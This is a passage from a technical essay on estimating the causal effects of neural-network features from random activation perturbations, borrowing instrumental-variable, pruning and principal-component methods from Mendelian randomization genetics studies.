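The estimator needs the inverse of $WCW^\top$, which exists only if the perturbations move the features in enough different ways. Sanderson and colleagues state the counting rule for genetics: there must be at least as many instruments as exposures. What counts is the number of independent directions, whatever the number of runs. Ten thousand draws along one vector $v$ yield a single equation,

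$$(w_F^\top v)\,\theta_F + (w_L^\top v)\,\theta_L = g^\top v,$$

which is also all that one careful edit along $v$ would have provided.

Ailer, Hartford and Kilbertus (2023), in *Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation*, consider a similar problem in biology. An experimenter can randomly assign antibiotics to mice, but each antibiotic shifts many species of gut bacteria at once, and there are far more species than antibiotics. The data still determine part of the effect. Someone experimenting on a network has less of this problem, because an activation with thousands of numbers can be perturbed in thousands of independent directions. Ailer and colleagues also note that, in a linear model, the distribution of the instruments doesn't affect which effects the data can identify. They use independent random signs, which would also work for a network, although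 the exact link to the smoothed gradient requires Gaussian noise.

Having enough directions doesn't help if the features respond to all of them in the same proportion. If $w_L = 2w_F$, every perturbation moves the legal reading by twice as much as formal tone, and no choice of $C$ can separate them. With three or more features, checking pairs is not enough. The reading direction for the earlier "professional register" feature lies midway between those for formal tone and legal subject matter, so its movement is always a fixed weighted sum of theirs, even though no two of the three respond in proportion. Every weighted combination of the readings, except the one with all weights zero, must change under at least one perturbation, which means $WCW^\top$ must have rank $K$. Features with a cosine of 0.9 meet this requirement, though noise in the data makes their separate effects harder to estimate.

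This requirement resembles an older result about sets of instruments. In the two-number example, the first component of $z$ is not a valid instrument for formal tone alone, because it also moves legal subject matter. Brito and Pearl (2013), in *Generalized Instrumental Variables*, a paper first presented in 2002, showed that instruments which fail individually can work as a group. Their informal definition of an *instrumental set* has three parts:

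- Each instrument is independent of every influence on the outcome that does not pass through the listed causes.
- It is possible to pair the instruments with the causes so that each instrument is associated with its own partner.
- No instrument is redundant, meaning that its association with the outcome does not come entirely from its correlation with the other instruments.

The precise version uses a diagram with an arrow for each direct effect. After deleting the arrows from the listed causes to the outcome, no open path may connect an instrument to the outcome, if necessary after holding some other variables fixed. The formal version also requires the paths from instruments to outcome to be distinct enough to supply separate equations. If these conditions hold, then solving a set of linear equations yields every effect, except at coincidental parameter values. For two instruments and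 two causes, the exceptions occur when the determinant of the table of responses is zero. In the example the determinant is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0 & 0.436\end{pmatrix} = 0.436.$$

The definition does not require the instruments to be independent. But geneticists usually insisted on nearly independent variants for MVMR, which is hard to do when all the useful variants lie in one region. In *Prediction of causal genes at GWAS loci with pleiotropic gene regulatory effects*, Khan, Ludl and colleagues (2024) applied Brito and Pearl's condition to several genes in one region and an equal number of non-redundant variants that directly affect them. These variants form an instrumental set, however strongly linked they are, provided they affect the disease only through those genes.

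Their argument adds up the paths that connect each variant to the disease. Every open path must end with an arrow from one of the genes to the disease, so the covariance between a variant and the disease is a sum of its covariances with the genes, each multiplied by that gene's effect. For perturbations, the same statement is

$$CW^\top\theta = Cg.$$

Correlation between the components multiplies both sides by the same matrix, and an invertible $C$ cancels.

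Give the two components in the example a correlation of 0.9 and variances of 1. The second component now has a covariance of 0.9 with hedging, although it still has no effect on hedging, because it tends to rise with the first. The two equations become

$$\theta_F + 1.292\,\theta_L = 1, \qquad 0.9\,\theta_F + 1.246\,\theta_L = 0.9,$$

and the solution is again 1 for formal tone and 0 for legal subject matter. The equations are more alike than before, so the same measurement error would do more damage, but the answer they define has not changed.

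Khan and colleagues point out that if a region has fewer causal variants than genes, including more variants that are only linked to the causal ones adds no information. Likewise, suppose an experimenter perturbs 101 components. One affects both features, and the other hundred affect neither the features nor the output but are all correlated with the first. Every component will be associated with both features, but together they will provide only one independent equation.

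When there are more instruments than features, sampling error usually prevents any $\theta$ from satisfying all the equations exactly, so the experimenter must choose how to weight them. Khan and colleagues show that the estimates converge on the true effects under any positive weighting if the assumptions hold. Weighting by the inverse of the instruments' covariance gives two-stage least squares, which has the smallest variance of these estimators in large samples when the outcome's errors have constant variance.

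### Sources of randomness in a deterministic network

A person's disease risk depends on many chance events, but a network given the same input and intervention always computes the same activations and output, as Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The randomness in the data comes from the experimenter's choice of prompts, the draws of $z$ and, if the behaviour is a written reply, the sampling of words.

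An estimate is therefore an average over a particular set of prompts and distribution of perturbations. Asiaee gives the example of a test that swaps each internal coordinate, with some fixed probability, for its value on another input. The interventions are much more severe at a swap probability of 0.5 than at 0.1, so the two tests support different claims. The strength of the noise matters for the same reason, as the cube example showed.

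When a feature's effect varies across prompts, spreading the same number of runs over more prompts also gives a more precise estimate of the average effect. For example, if the effect of formal tone has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, 100 draws on each of 100 prompts give the average effect a standard error of 0.05 from this variation alone. One draw on each of 10,000 prompts reduces this part of the error to 0.005 with the same number of perturbed runs. Standard errors that treat repeated draws on one prompt as separate prompts will be too small.

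As with the coin toss, $\hat\theta$ is a plain average of the prompts' effects when the features are linear readings of the perturbed activation. With SAE features, it may not be. Suppose one perturbation always raises formal tone by 1, but raises legal subject matter by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Formal tone has no effect on any prompt. Legal subject matter raises hedging by 0.4 per unit on the first half and has no effect on the second. On average, the perturbation raises hedging by 0.2, formal tone by 1 and legal subject matter by 0, so the regression assigns formal tone an effect of 0.2.

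Economists have studied this problem. *Interacting Treatments with Endogenous Takeup* (2023) summarises a result by Bhuller and Sigstad on when two-stage least squares with several treatments gives a proper weighted average of the effects, with no negative weights, however much the effects vary. One condition is "no cross effects", which roughly means that the variation used to estimate one treatment's effect must not shift another treatment within any group of cases. Linear readings satisfy this condition automatically. For SAE features, an experimenter could check whether the responses to a perturbation differ between types of prompt.

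### Running each prompt twice

Random draws remove prompt-level confounding on average, but running each prompt with and without the perturbation and subtracting the outputs removes it exactly.

Subtracting within pairs can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose hedging scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 2, while the perturbation shifts the feature with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 unpaired runs, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.2 per unit. If subtraction leaves unexplained variation with a standard deviation of only 0.02, 10,000 pairs reduce the standard error to 0.002.

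Much of the remaining noise may come from curvature in the output's response. When $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, the squared terms in that response do not correlate with $z$, so they add noise without biasing the slope. Comparing a run at $+z$ with a run at $-z$, instead of with the unperturbed run, cancels these terms completely.

Pairing helps less with sampled text, because two replies to the same prompt can differ even without a perturbation. Let $u^2$ be the variance between prompts and $s^2$ the variance from sampling words. An unpaired score has variance $u^2 + s^2$, and the difference between two independently sampled replies to the same prompt has variance $2s^2$. Pairing single replies therefore increases the variance when $s^2 > u^2$. Averaging several unperturbed replies per prompt reduces the variance of the difference.

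The baseline must also match the edited run in everything except the edit. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) studies networks that decide auctions, and multiplies one SAE feature at a time by a chosen dose, where 0 removes the feature and 1 leaves it unchanged. It compares each edited run with the same auction at a dose of 1 rather than with the original network, because passing an activation through an SAE changes it slightly even without an edit.

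### How an experimenter can lose independence

Multiplying a feature by a dose makes the size of the change depend on how active the feature already is, which can undo the benefit of randomizing. Suppose a feature has no effect on hedging and has an activation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the rest. The prompts with an activation of 3 score 2 points higher on hedging for unrelated reasons. The experimenter runs each prompt once, tossing a coin to decide whether to set the feature to zero or leave it unchanged.

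With the coin as the instrument, hedging is the same on average in both groups and the estimated effect is correctly zero. If the experimenter instead uses the amount subtracted as the instrument, the estimate is −0.5 per unit, because the largest subtractions all fall on high-scoring prompts. Comparing each prompt with its own baseline, as the auction paper does, removes this bias, but prompts on which the feature is more active still count for more in the average.

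Scaling Gaussian noise to the length of each activation is less harmful. The noise still averages to zero on every prompt, so it does not correlate with the prompt's content, but prompts with long activations get extra weight. Drawing $z$ independently of the activation avoids both problems.

Discarding draws after seeing the output is another way to lose independence. Strong perturbations sometimes produce gibberish, which an experimenter might discard. Suppose half the prompts are hard, with a hedging score of 2, and half are easy, with a score of 0. A perturbation has no effect on hedging but turns half the replies to hard prompts into gibberish. Once those are discarded, only a third of the remaining perturbed replies come from hard prompts, so their average score is 0.67, compared with 1 for the unperturbed replies. The perturbation appears to reduce hedging by a third of a point. Pairing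 each remaining reply with the unperturbed reply to the same prompt would fix this example, since the two scores are equal. Pairing would not help if the experimenter discarded pairs because the score changed too much, since that removes the largest effects.

Geneticists face the same difficulty when people drop out of a study for reasons related to their health. *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization* handles missing exposure data by replacing the first-stage regression with one that corrects for selection. An experimenter working with a network can keep every run and score gibberish by a rule fixed in advance. Excluding prompts based on their unperturbed replies is also safe, because the perturbation cannot have affected those replies.

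Stopping as soon as the result looks convincing makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, even though it doesn't change how the experimenter drew $z$. Asiaee proposes intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks them. Under the same framework, the experimenter can focus on perturbations that gave interesting results, as long as they choose the new distribution before seeing the next score. Each result is then weighted by the perturbation's probability under the original plan divided by its probability under the new one. If at least half the draws still follow the original plan, no weight exceeds 2. Asiaee's guarantees apply to averages of scores between 0 and 1, so an interval for $\hat\theta$, which involves inverting a matrix of averages, would need a further calculation.

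## How pruning and principal components treat correlated perturbations

Pruning and principal components are useful only when an experimenter correlates the components of $z$ instead of drawing each one independently. The usual reason for correlating them is to keep the perturbed activations close to those that real text produces.

### Where the correlation comes from

Noise is *isotropic* if its components are independent and have equal variance. Pruning has no duplicate components to remove from such noise, and principal component analysis has no leading directions to find because the variance is the same in every direction.

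Real activations are far from isotropic, and perturbations that imitate them share their correlations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) samples random points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used the difference between two such points as a perturbation. This difference has twice the covariance of real activations, so its components have the same correlations. At a given length, it changed GPT-2's next-word predictions more than isotropic noise did, and about as much as the difference between two real activations. Larger effects are easier to measure, so imitating real activations is useful in practice as well as more realistic.

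Directions from earlier interpretability work can overlap heavily. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 *contrastive directions*, each the mean difference between stories that show a concept and matching stories that show its opposite. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.94 with empathy versus indifference and 0.85 with care versus harm, but its median cosine with all the others was 0.16.

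Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found a cosine of 0.68 between the directions for extraversion and openness. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 among three directions meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful, each derived from a different cue in the prompt. SAE directions can also overlap. In toy models, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that when two features are positively correlated, the SAE's direction for one contains some of the other.

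This overlap may or may not produce correlated instruments, depending on what the experimenter records. Suppose $z = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 and the experimenter draws the weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ independently with equal variance. The weights are uncorrelated instruments, although they may move the features in similar proportions. But the projections of $z$ onto the two directions, $v_1^\top z$ and $v_2^\top z$, have a correlation of 0.994. Recording the weights instead avoids that correlation and takes no extra work.

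Overlap also concentrates the noise when there are many directions. Scherbakov and colleagues report figures for one layer of Qwen3-8B, where an activation has thousands of dimensions. By those figures, if an experimenter gave all 1,036 contrastive directions independent weights of equal variance, four directions would account for half the variance of the resulting perturbation, and 46 would account for 90%.

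Patching in activations from other prompts creates correlation between components if there are few donor prompts. With two donors, each component of the patched activation takes one of two values, so any two components that vary at all are perfectly correlated. With eleven donors, the patched activations vary in at most ten dimensions, and two components that are unrelated in ordinary text would still typically have a correlation of around ±0.3 by chance.

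Patches on the same prompt also overlap because each one subtracts the original activation $h$ before adding the donor's. If the original and two donor activations are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two patches have a cosine similarity of 0.5 whatever the donors contain. In GPT-2, Lee and Heimersheim found that perturbations that subtract the original activation changed the output more than comparable perturbations without the subtraction. The subtraction also makes the patch depend on the prompt, which violates independence. An experimenter who picks donors at random should therefore use the donor's activation as the instrument, not the difference between it and $h$.

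### Why independent perturbations are unnatural

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that mixing coordinates from different natural activations eventually produces an unnatural one, for almost any shape the natural activations might fill. Suppose they fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The only exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, because it is the only shape in which each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others.

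Features behave the same way. Suppose formal tone and legal subject matter each have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and a correlation of 0.99. Their difference then has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Raising formal tone by 1 and lowering legal subject matter by 1 shifts that difference by 2, or about 14 standard deviations. Raising both by 1 matches how they usually vary, but it can't show which of them causes hedging.

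Later layers may not process perturbations as they do natural activations, even when the perturbations have the right correlations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with random ones that had the same mean and covariance. Real activations generally grew longer as they passed through the next layers, while the random ones often shrank. At the best layer in each of three models, this difference in growth separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Random activations that matched only the typical length of real ones were even easier to distinguish from them.

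That experiment replaced whole activations, a much bigger change than a small perturbation to a real one. Still, it suggests that matching the covariance produces correlated perturbations that are not fully realistic.

### How near-duplicates distort the estimate

Correlation between perturbations does not bias the estimate when the assumptions hold, since $C$ cancels. But it can cause numerical problems, because the summary-data formula uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, which contains the perturbations' correlations. If one perturbation is an exact weighted sum of others, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. If one is almost a weighted sum of others, the problem is *ill-conditioned*, meaning that the inverse exists but has very large entries, which magnify small errors in the data.

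The usual measure is the *condition number*, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix divided by the smallest. For two perturbations with equal standard errors and a correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

which gives 19 at a correlation of 0.9, 199 at 0.99 and 1,999 at 0.999. Batool and colleagues say that there is no universal threshold, but that values over 100 are a cause for concern.

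For example, suppose two perturbations have a correlation of 0.999 and equal standard errors. Their measured associations are 0.50 and 0.46 with formal tone, and 0.18 and 0.20 with hedging. Alone, the first perturbation gives an estimate of 0.36 for the effect of formal tone on hedging, and the second gives 0.43, but the formula for correlated instruments combines them into an estimate of −0.30.

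This happens because the formula gives the difference between the perturbations 1,999 times as much weight as their sum. The stronger perturbation has the larger association with formal tone but the smaller association with hedging, so the difference points to a negative effect. The formula also gives a standard error about half that of the stronger perturbation alone, even though the weaker one is a near-duplicate and adds almost no information. In *MendelianRandomization v0.9.0*, a guide to a widely used software package, Patel, Ye and colleagues (2023) advise analysts to check their inputs when adding correlated variants shrinks the standard error by a factor of two or three.

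In *Mendelian randomization with fine-mapped genetic data*, Burgess, Zuber and colleagues (2017) trace such results to inconsistencies in the data. Published associations may be rounded, and the correlations often come from different people than the associations. In a study of testosterone and heart disease, they found that light pruning left a correlation matrix whose inverse had an entry of over 10 million.

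Analysing a single set of runs at full precision avoids most of these inconsistencies. If the features are linear functions of the perturbed activation, regressing $\Delta Y$ on $\Delta X$ doesn't require inverting the perturbations' covariance matrix. The inconsistencies can reappear when the associations with the features and with the behaviour are estimated from separate sets of runs.

### Pruning and conditional selection

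Pruning removes near-duplicates before the regression. Batool and colleagues use the following procedure, with perturbations here in place of variants:

1. Keep the perturbation with the strongest statistical evidence of an association with any of the features, meaning the lowest p-value.
2. Drop every other perturbation whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold, such as 0.6, in either direction.
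3. Repeat with those that remain until each perturbation has been kept or dropped.

A loose pruning threshold leaves near-duplicate perturbations in the analysis, while a strict one may leave too few to estimate every effect. Batool and colleagues note that with three traits and 100 simulated variants, a threshold of 0.1 would often leave three variants or fewer.

Pruning compares perturbations only in pairs, so it can miss collinearity among three or more. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent with equal variance, and let $z_3$ be their sum. The correlation of $z_3$ with each is 0.71, so pruning at 0.8 keeps all three, even though their correlation matrix has no inverse. Burgess and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics, where a region contains only a few distinct combinations of variants.

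The sign of each correlation doesn't matter for pruning, but it does for the regression that follows. Patel and colleagues warn that many genetic tools report only squared correlations, and that using the wrong signs can make the estimates wrong. In a network, an experimenter who reverses the direction of one perturbation must also reverse the signs of its correlations with the others.

*Conditional selection* also starts with the strongest perturbation. At each later step, it adds the one with the strongest association with any feature after accounting for the perturbations already chosen. Batool and colleagues stop when no remaining variant has a conditional p-value below 0.001. The method seldom selects two near-duplicates, because the second usually adds little, but some selected perturbations may still be highly correlated. Conditional selection takes more computation than pruning because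 the associations change at every step.

Either procedure can favour perturbations that look strong partly by luck. Burgess and colleagues note that this selection need not bias the associations with the outcome if those are estimated in a separate sample. An experimenter can likewise choose perturbations using one set of runs and measure their effects on behaviour in another.

### The component method

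Principal components combine perturbations instead of discarding them. Batool and colleagues start from a weighted correlation matrix, whose entry for perturbations $j$ and $l$ is

$$\Psi_{jl} = \frac{\left(\sum_k |\hat\beta_{X,jk}|\right)\left(\sum_k |\hat\beta_{X,lk}|\right)}{\operatorname{se}(\hat\beta_{Y,j})\,\operatorname{se}(\hat\beta_{Y,l})}\;\rho_{jl}.$$

Here $\rho_{jl}$ is the correlation between perturbations $j$ and $l$, which lets the method group near-duplicates. The term $\sum_k |\hat\beta_{X,jk}|$ adds up the absolute values of perturbation $j$'s associations with all the features, so perturbations that move the features more get more weight. Dividing by the standard errors gives more weight to perturbations whose associations with the behaviour are more precise.

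Without these weights, a large block of correlated perturbations could dominate the components even if it barely moved the features. Burgess and colleagues introduced the weighting for a single trait. They point out that if only one variant in a region affects the trait, a single component can account for all the weighted variance, even when there are other, uncorrelated variants.

The next step is to find the eigenvectors of $\Psi$. Each eigenvector is a list of weights that combines the perturbations into one component, and its eigenvalue is the weighted variance that the component carries. The analyst orders the components by eigenvalue and keeps the smallest number that together account for 99% of the total. With the chosen eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the transformed data are

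$$\tilde\beta_X = V^\top\hat\beta_X, \qquad \tilde\beta_Y = V^\top\hat\beta_Y, \qquad \tilde\Sigma = V^\top\Sigma V,$$

and the analyst puts them into the summary-data formula in place of the originals, so that each component supplies one data point. In a study of three proteins and stroke, Batool and colleagues pruned at 0.4 and had 75 variants left, with a condition number of 1,224. The component method reduced a larger set to 30 components with a condition number of 24.9.

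They also give a version that uses *limited-information maximum likelihood* (LIML), which allows for errors in the associations with the features as well as with the behaviour. For any trial values of the effects, the mismatch between the two sets of associations is $e(\theta) = \hat\beta_Y - \hat\beta_X\theta$. LIML chooses the effects that minimise

$$Q(\theta) = e(\theta)^\top\,\Omega(\theta)^{-1}\,e(\theta),$$

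where $\Omega(\theta)$ combines both sources of error. It depends on $\theta$ because errors in a feature's associations matter more when the feature has a larger effect. The component version replaces $e$ with $V^\top e$ and $\Omega$ with $V^\top\Omega V$. If the experimenter knows the associations with the features exactly, as with linear readings and a known $C$, LIML gives the same answer as the ordinary regression.

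### When both methods discard the useful difference

Suppose two perturbations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.99. Raising $z_1$ by 1 while $z_2$ stays fixed raises formal tone by 1 and legal subject matter by 0.2. Raising $z_2$ by 1 while $z_1$ stays fixed raises legal subject matter by 1 and formal tone by 0.2. Only formal tone affects hedging, by 0.4 per unit.

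By symmetry, $\Psi$ gives both perturbations the same weight, so the components are their sum and their difference. The sum carries 99.5% of the variance and the difference carries 0.5%, so the 99% rule keeps only the sum. When both perturbations rise by 1, each feature rises by 1.2 and hedging rises by 0.48. The experimenter therefore has a single equation,

$$1.2\,\theta_F + 1.2\,\theta_L = 0.48.$$

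It fits an effect of 0.4 for formal tone and none for legal subject matter, or the reverse, or 0.2 for each. LIML can't distinguish between these answers either, because each reduces the mismatch to zero.

Pruning doesn't help, because any threshold below 0.99 leaves only one perturbation, say $z_1$. Its associations are 1.198 with formal tone and 1.190 with legal subject matter, because $z_2$ nearly always rises with it. That again gives one equation for two effects.

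The discarded component provides the missing equation. When $z_1$ rises by 1 and $z_2$ falls by 1, formal tone rises by 0.8, legal subject matter falls by 0.8 and hedging rises by 0.32, so the effect of formal tone must exceed that of legal subject matter by 0.4. Together with the first equation, this gives the correct effects of 0.4 for formal tone and 0 for legal subject matter.

The difference between the perturbations is usually small, so estimating the difference between the two effects as precisely as their sum takes about 450 times as many runs. That may still be feasible. With 10,000 paired runs and unexplained variation of 0.02, as in the earlier pairing example, the estimated effect of formal tone would have a standard error of about 0.002 if both components were kept.

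Conditional selection could also succeed here. After choosing $z_1$, it would test whether $z_2$ moves either feature further, and enough runs would show that $z_2$ does.

The correlation at which each rule fails depends on its threshold. For two perturbations with equal weight:

| Correlation | Condition number | Variance in the difference | 99% rule | 99.9% rule | Pruning at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
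| 0.7 | 5.7 | 15% | keeps both | keeps both | keeps both |
| 0.9 | 19 | 5% | keeps both | keeps both | keeps one |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.5% | keeps one | keeps both | keeps one |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.05% | keeps one | keeps one | keeps one |

At a correlation of 0.9, the component method succeeds where pruning fails. The software that Patel and colleagues describe uses a 99.9% threshold by default, which would also keep both components at a correlation of 0.99. But Batool and colleagues recommend light pruning before computing components, for example by requiring squared correlations below 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, the squared correlation is 0.98, so this pruning would already have removed one of the perturbations.

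A higher threshold only delays the failure, because the method ranks components by strength, not by how well they separate the features. The matrix $\Psi$ contains no information about which feature each perturbation moves. A perturbation that raises both features by 1 has a total strength of 2, and so does one that raises formal tone by 1 and lowers legal subject matter by 1. Swapping any perturbation's associations with the two features would leave $\Psi$ unchanged.

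With many perturbations, a useful difference can account for a tiny part of the total variance. If the 1,036 contrastive directions have independent weights of variance 1, the total variance is 1,036, and the 99% rule may discard up to about 10 units. The directions for warmth and empathy contribute only 0.057 units along the difference between them. Unless other directions also separate warmth from empathy, the rule could easily discard that difference.

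A low condition number doesn't guarantee that the features can be separated either. Two uncorrelated perturbations that each raise both features by the same amount have a condition number of 1. Pruning keeps both perturbations and the 99% rule keeps both components, but the two give the same equation. The condition number of $\Sigma$ reflects how correlated the perturbations are, not whether they move the features in different proportions.

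### Drawing perturbations along the contrast

Unlike a geneticist, an experimenter can draw a perturbation that moves the two features apart.

When two features overlap, pushing along either feature's own direction moves both, as with the single edits discussed earlier. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness also affected carelessness, though less strongly.

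A push along a *contrast*, a weighted difference between two features' directions, can change one feature's linear reading without changing the other's unless the directions are exactly parallel. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that two features can change independently only if their directions are at right angles, which is true of pushes along the features' own directions.

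For example, suppose the reading directions for formal tone and legal subject matter have a cosine of 0.9. A step of length 1 along their sum raises both readings by 0.97. A step of the same length along their difference, $w_F - w_L$, has a smaller effect but moves the readings in opposite directions, raising formal tone by 0.22 and lowering legal subject matter by 0.22.

For any number of features with linearly independent reading directions, the experimenter can draw a list $a$ of independent random numbers, one per feature, and add

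$$z = W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}a.$$

The readings then change by $Wz = a$, so each feature changes by an independent random amount. $z$ is also the shortest perturbation that produces those changes.

With two features, the recipe amounts to removing from each direction whatever it shares with the other. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for three aspects of empathetic replies: acknowledging emotions, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions. They removed from each direction the part that the other two could account for. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the cosine between the directions for interpreting and asking questions from −0.45 to +0.45.

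The sign changes because, if two unit vectors have a cosine of $c$, removing from each its component along the other leaves two vectors with a cosine of $-c$. The remaining overlap is harmless for this purpose, because a push along either adjusted vector leaves the other's original reading unchanged. Making the vectors perpendicular to each other is not enough. If $w_F$ is kept and $w_L$ is replaced by its part perpendicular to $w_F$, a push along the new vector moves only the legal reading, but a push along $w_F$ still moves both.

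If two directions have a cosine of 0.9 and the noise has a fixed average squared length, the total variance of the two estimated effects is lowest when about 81% of the noise variance lies along the difference between the directions and 19% along their sum. This total is 28% lower than with an equal split.

Leaving out other directions helps much more. In an activation with 4,000 numbers, only 2/4,000 of the variance of isotropic noise lies in the plane of the two reading directions. Confining the noise to that plane moves the readings about 45 times as far for the same perturbation length, but it cannot reveal the effects of anything outside the plane.

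Small contrast perturbations can be realistic. Recall the two features with a correlation of 0.99 across prompts, whose difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. If an experimenter imitated the features' natural variation at a tenth of its size, to keep the network's response close to linear, the perturbations would change the difference by only about 0.014. Independent changes to the two readings, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, would change the difference by about 0.14, as much as it already varies between prompts. The standard error of the difference between the two effects would then be a tenth as large, if the unexplained variation stayed the same.

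Controlling the readings at one layer does not guarantee control over the same qualities in the reply. In Llama, the directions for asking questions and acknowledging emotions were almost at right angles (cosine 0.08), but steering towards questions raised the question score by 0.57 and lowered the emotion score by 0.225, both on a scale from 0 to 2. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may have taken up space in the reply that would otherwise have gone to acknowledging emotions.

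Another option is to define side effects by the model's output. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* describes "dual steering", which changes a target concept while disturbing the probabilities of unrelated concepts as little as possible. This suits someone who wants to control a model, but it is risky for attribution because, if hedging counts as one of the unrelated concepts, the method will select perturbations that suppress the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

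Removing what directions share can also weaken their effects. Bhandari and colleagues tried making all five of their personality directions perpendicular, and steering became much less effective. They settled on doing this only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They explain the weaker steering as a result of pushing the directions outside the model's natural range. It is also consistent with the shared part having produced much of the behaviour, in which case the remaining contrast should have little effect.

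A contrast between similar directions is also sensitive to errors in estimating them. When Scherbakov and colleagues estimated the same direction twice, each time from 128 new stories per side, the two estimates typically had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. The directions for warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.94, so a contrast between them built from that many stories would probably be mostly error. With 500 stories per side, the cosine between estimates of the same direction rose to about 0.99, and the researchers could distinguish each of the 1,036 directions from its nearest neighbour.

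## How the two choices performed in genetic studies

Geneticists cannot draw perturbations along a contrast, so they have had to test how well pruning and principal components handle the correlations that occur naturally among variants. Simulations are the most informative tests because researchers set the true effects and can count how often each method gets them right.

### A simulation with known effects

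Batool and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 20,000 people each. The three traits in the simulated region had effects of 0.4, 0 and −0.6 on the outcome, and each trait shared a confounder with the outcome. The researchers used one half of each dataset to estimate the variants' associations with the traits and the correlations between variants, and the other half to estimate the variants' associations with the outcome.

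They counted how often each method's 95% confidence interval excluded zero. For the first trait, this frequency is the method's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect. For the second trait, which has no effect, it is the false-positive rate and should be 5%. As a benchmark, they included an analysis restricted to the 15 variants that influence the traits, which an analyst could not identify in real data. "Weighted regression" in the table is the summary-data formula for correlated variants, and LIML is the version that allows for errors in the associations with the traits.

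| Estimator | Variants used | Mean estimate, first trait (true value 0.4) | Power, first trait | False positives, second trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression | The 15 causal variants | 0.353 | 81.4% | 7.4% |
| Weighted regression | Pruned at 0.4 | 0.304 | 57.4% | 7.5% |
| Weighted regression | Pruned at 0.6 | 0.207 | 60.9% | 9.1% |
| Weighted regression | Pruned at 0.8 | −0.083 | 76.5% | 75.4% |
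| Weighted regression | Components | 0.296 | 69.3% | 7.1% |
| LIML | The 15 causal variants | 0.379 | 81.4% | 6.2% |
| LIML | Pruned at 0.4 | 0.340 | 58.9% | 7.3% |
| LIML | Pruned at 0.6 | 0.316 | 77.0% | 20.2% |
| LIML | Pruned at 0.8 | 0.083 | 78.8% | 76.6% |
| LIML | Components | 0.347 | 74.5% | 8.7% |

With pruning at 0.8, the weighted regression's average estimates had the wrong sign for both real effects (+0.220 instead of −0.6 for the third trait). Its estimates for the first trait had a standard deviation of 0.417, but the reported standard error averaged only 0.051. Intervals about eight times too narrow exclude zero most of the time, whether or not there is a real effect, so power seems high but is almost the same as the false-positive rate.

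Components had clearly more power than pruning at a threshold of 0.4, with about the same rate of false positives. That rate was slightly above 5%, but so was the benchmark's, so the excess was not due to using components. Components shrank the first effect from 0.4 to 0.296 and the third from −0.6 to −0.476. Batool and colleagues attribute this to weak-instrument bias, which comes from noise in the measured associations with the traits. LIML reduced the shrinkage but gave more variable estimates.

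Root-mean-square error combines shrinkage and variability in a single measure. For the weighted regression and the first trait, this error was about 0.19 after pruning at 0.4, 0.17 with components and 0.14 with the 15 causal variants. Components therefore recovered about half of the accuracy that pruning lost.

Conditional selection, which adds variants one at a time if they add new information about a trait, performed very similarly to components. It is slow, so Batool and colleagues ran it on only the first 1,000 datasets. Its mean estimate for the first trait was 0.334, with 73.3% power and 7.4% false positives. On the same datasets, weighted regression with components gave 0.299, 70.8% and 5.8%, and LIML with components gave 0.349, 76.3% and 7.1%. They rank components higher because the weighted regression estimates varied less and LIML had more power. But the root-mean-square errors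 for the first trait were nearly equal, at about 0.15 for conditional selection and 0.16 for both component versions. This is encouraging for anyone worried about components discarding the contrast between two near-duplicates, since conditional selection can keep it.

Components also had higher power and precision than pruning at 0.4 in every variation of the simulation, including those with weaker variants, stronger correlations, larger effects and a correlation matrix from real people. But the false positive rate with components reached 12.8% for the weighted regression when the effects were larger, and 13.9% for LIML when the variants were weaker. LIML also requires the correlations between traits as an input. When the traits shared confounders and the analysis wrongly assumed no correlation, the false positive rate was 10.0–10.9%, and supplying the right correlations only lowered it to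 8.2–10.3%.

### When the threshold decides the answer

The true effects are unknown in real data, but an analyst can at least check whether the answer depends on an arbitrary setting. Batool and colleagues did this for MCP-1, MCP-3 and eotaxin-1, three inflammatory proteins whose genes lie next to each other. Earlier work had linked MCP-1 to stroke, but variants in the region affect all three proteins. The table gives each protein's estimated effect on the log odds of stroke, with the p-value in brackets.

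| Method | Instruments | Condition number | MCP-1 | MCP-3 | Eotaxin-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
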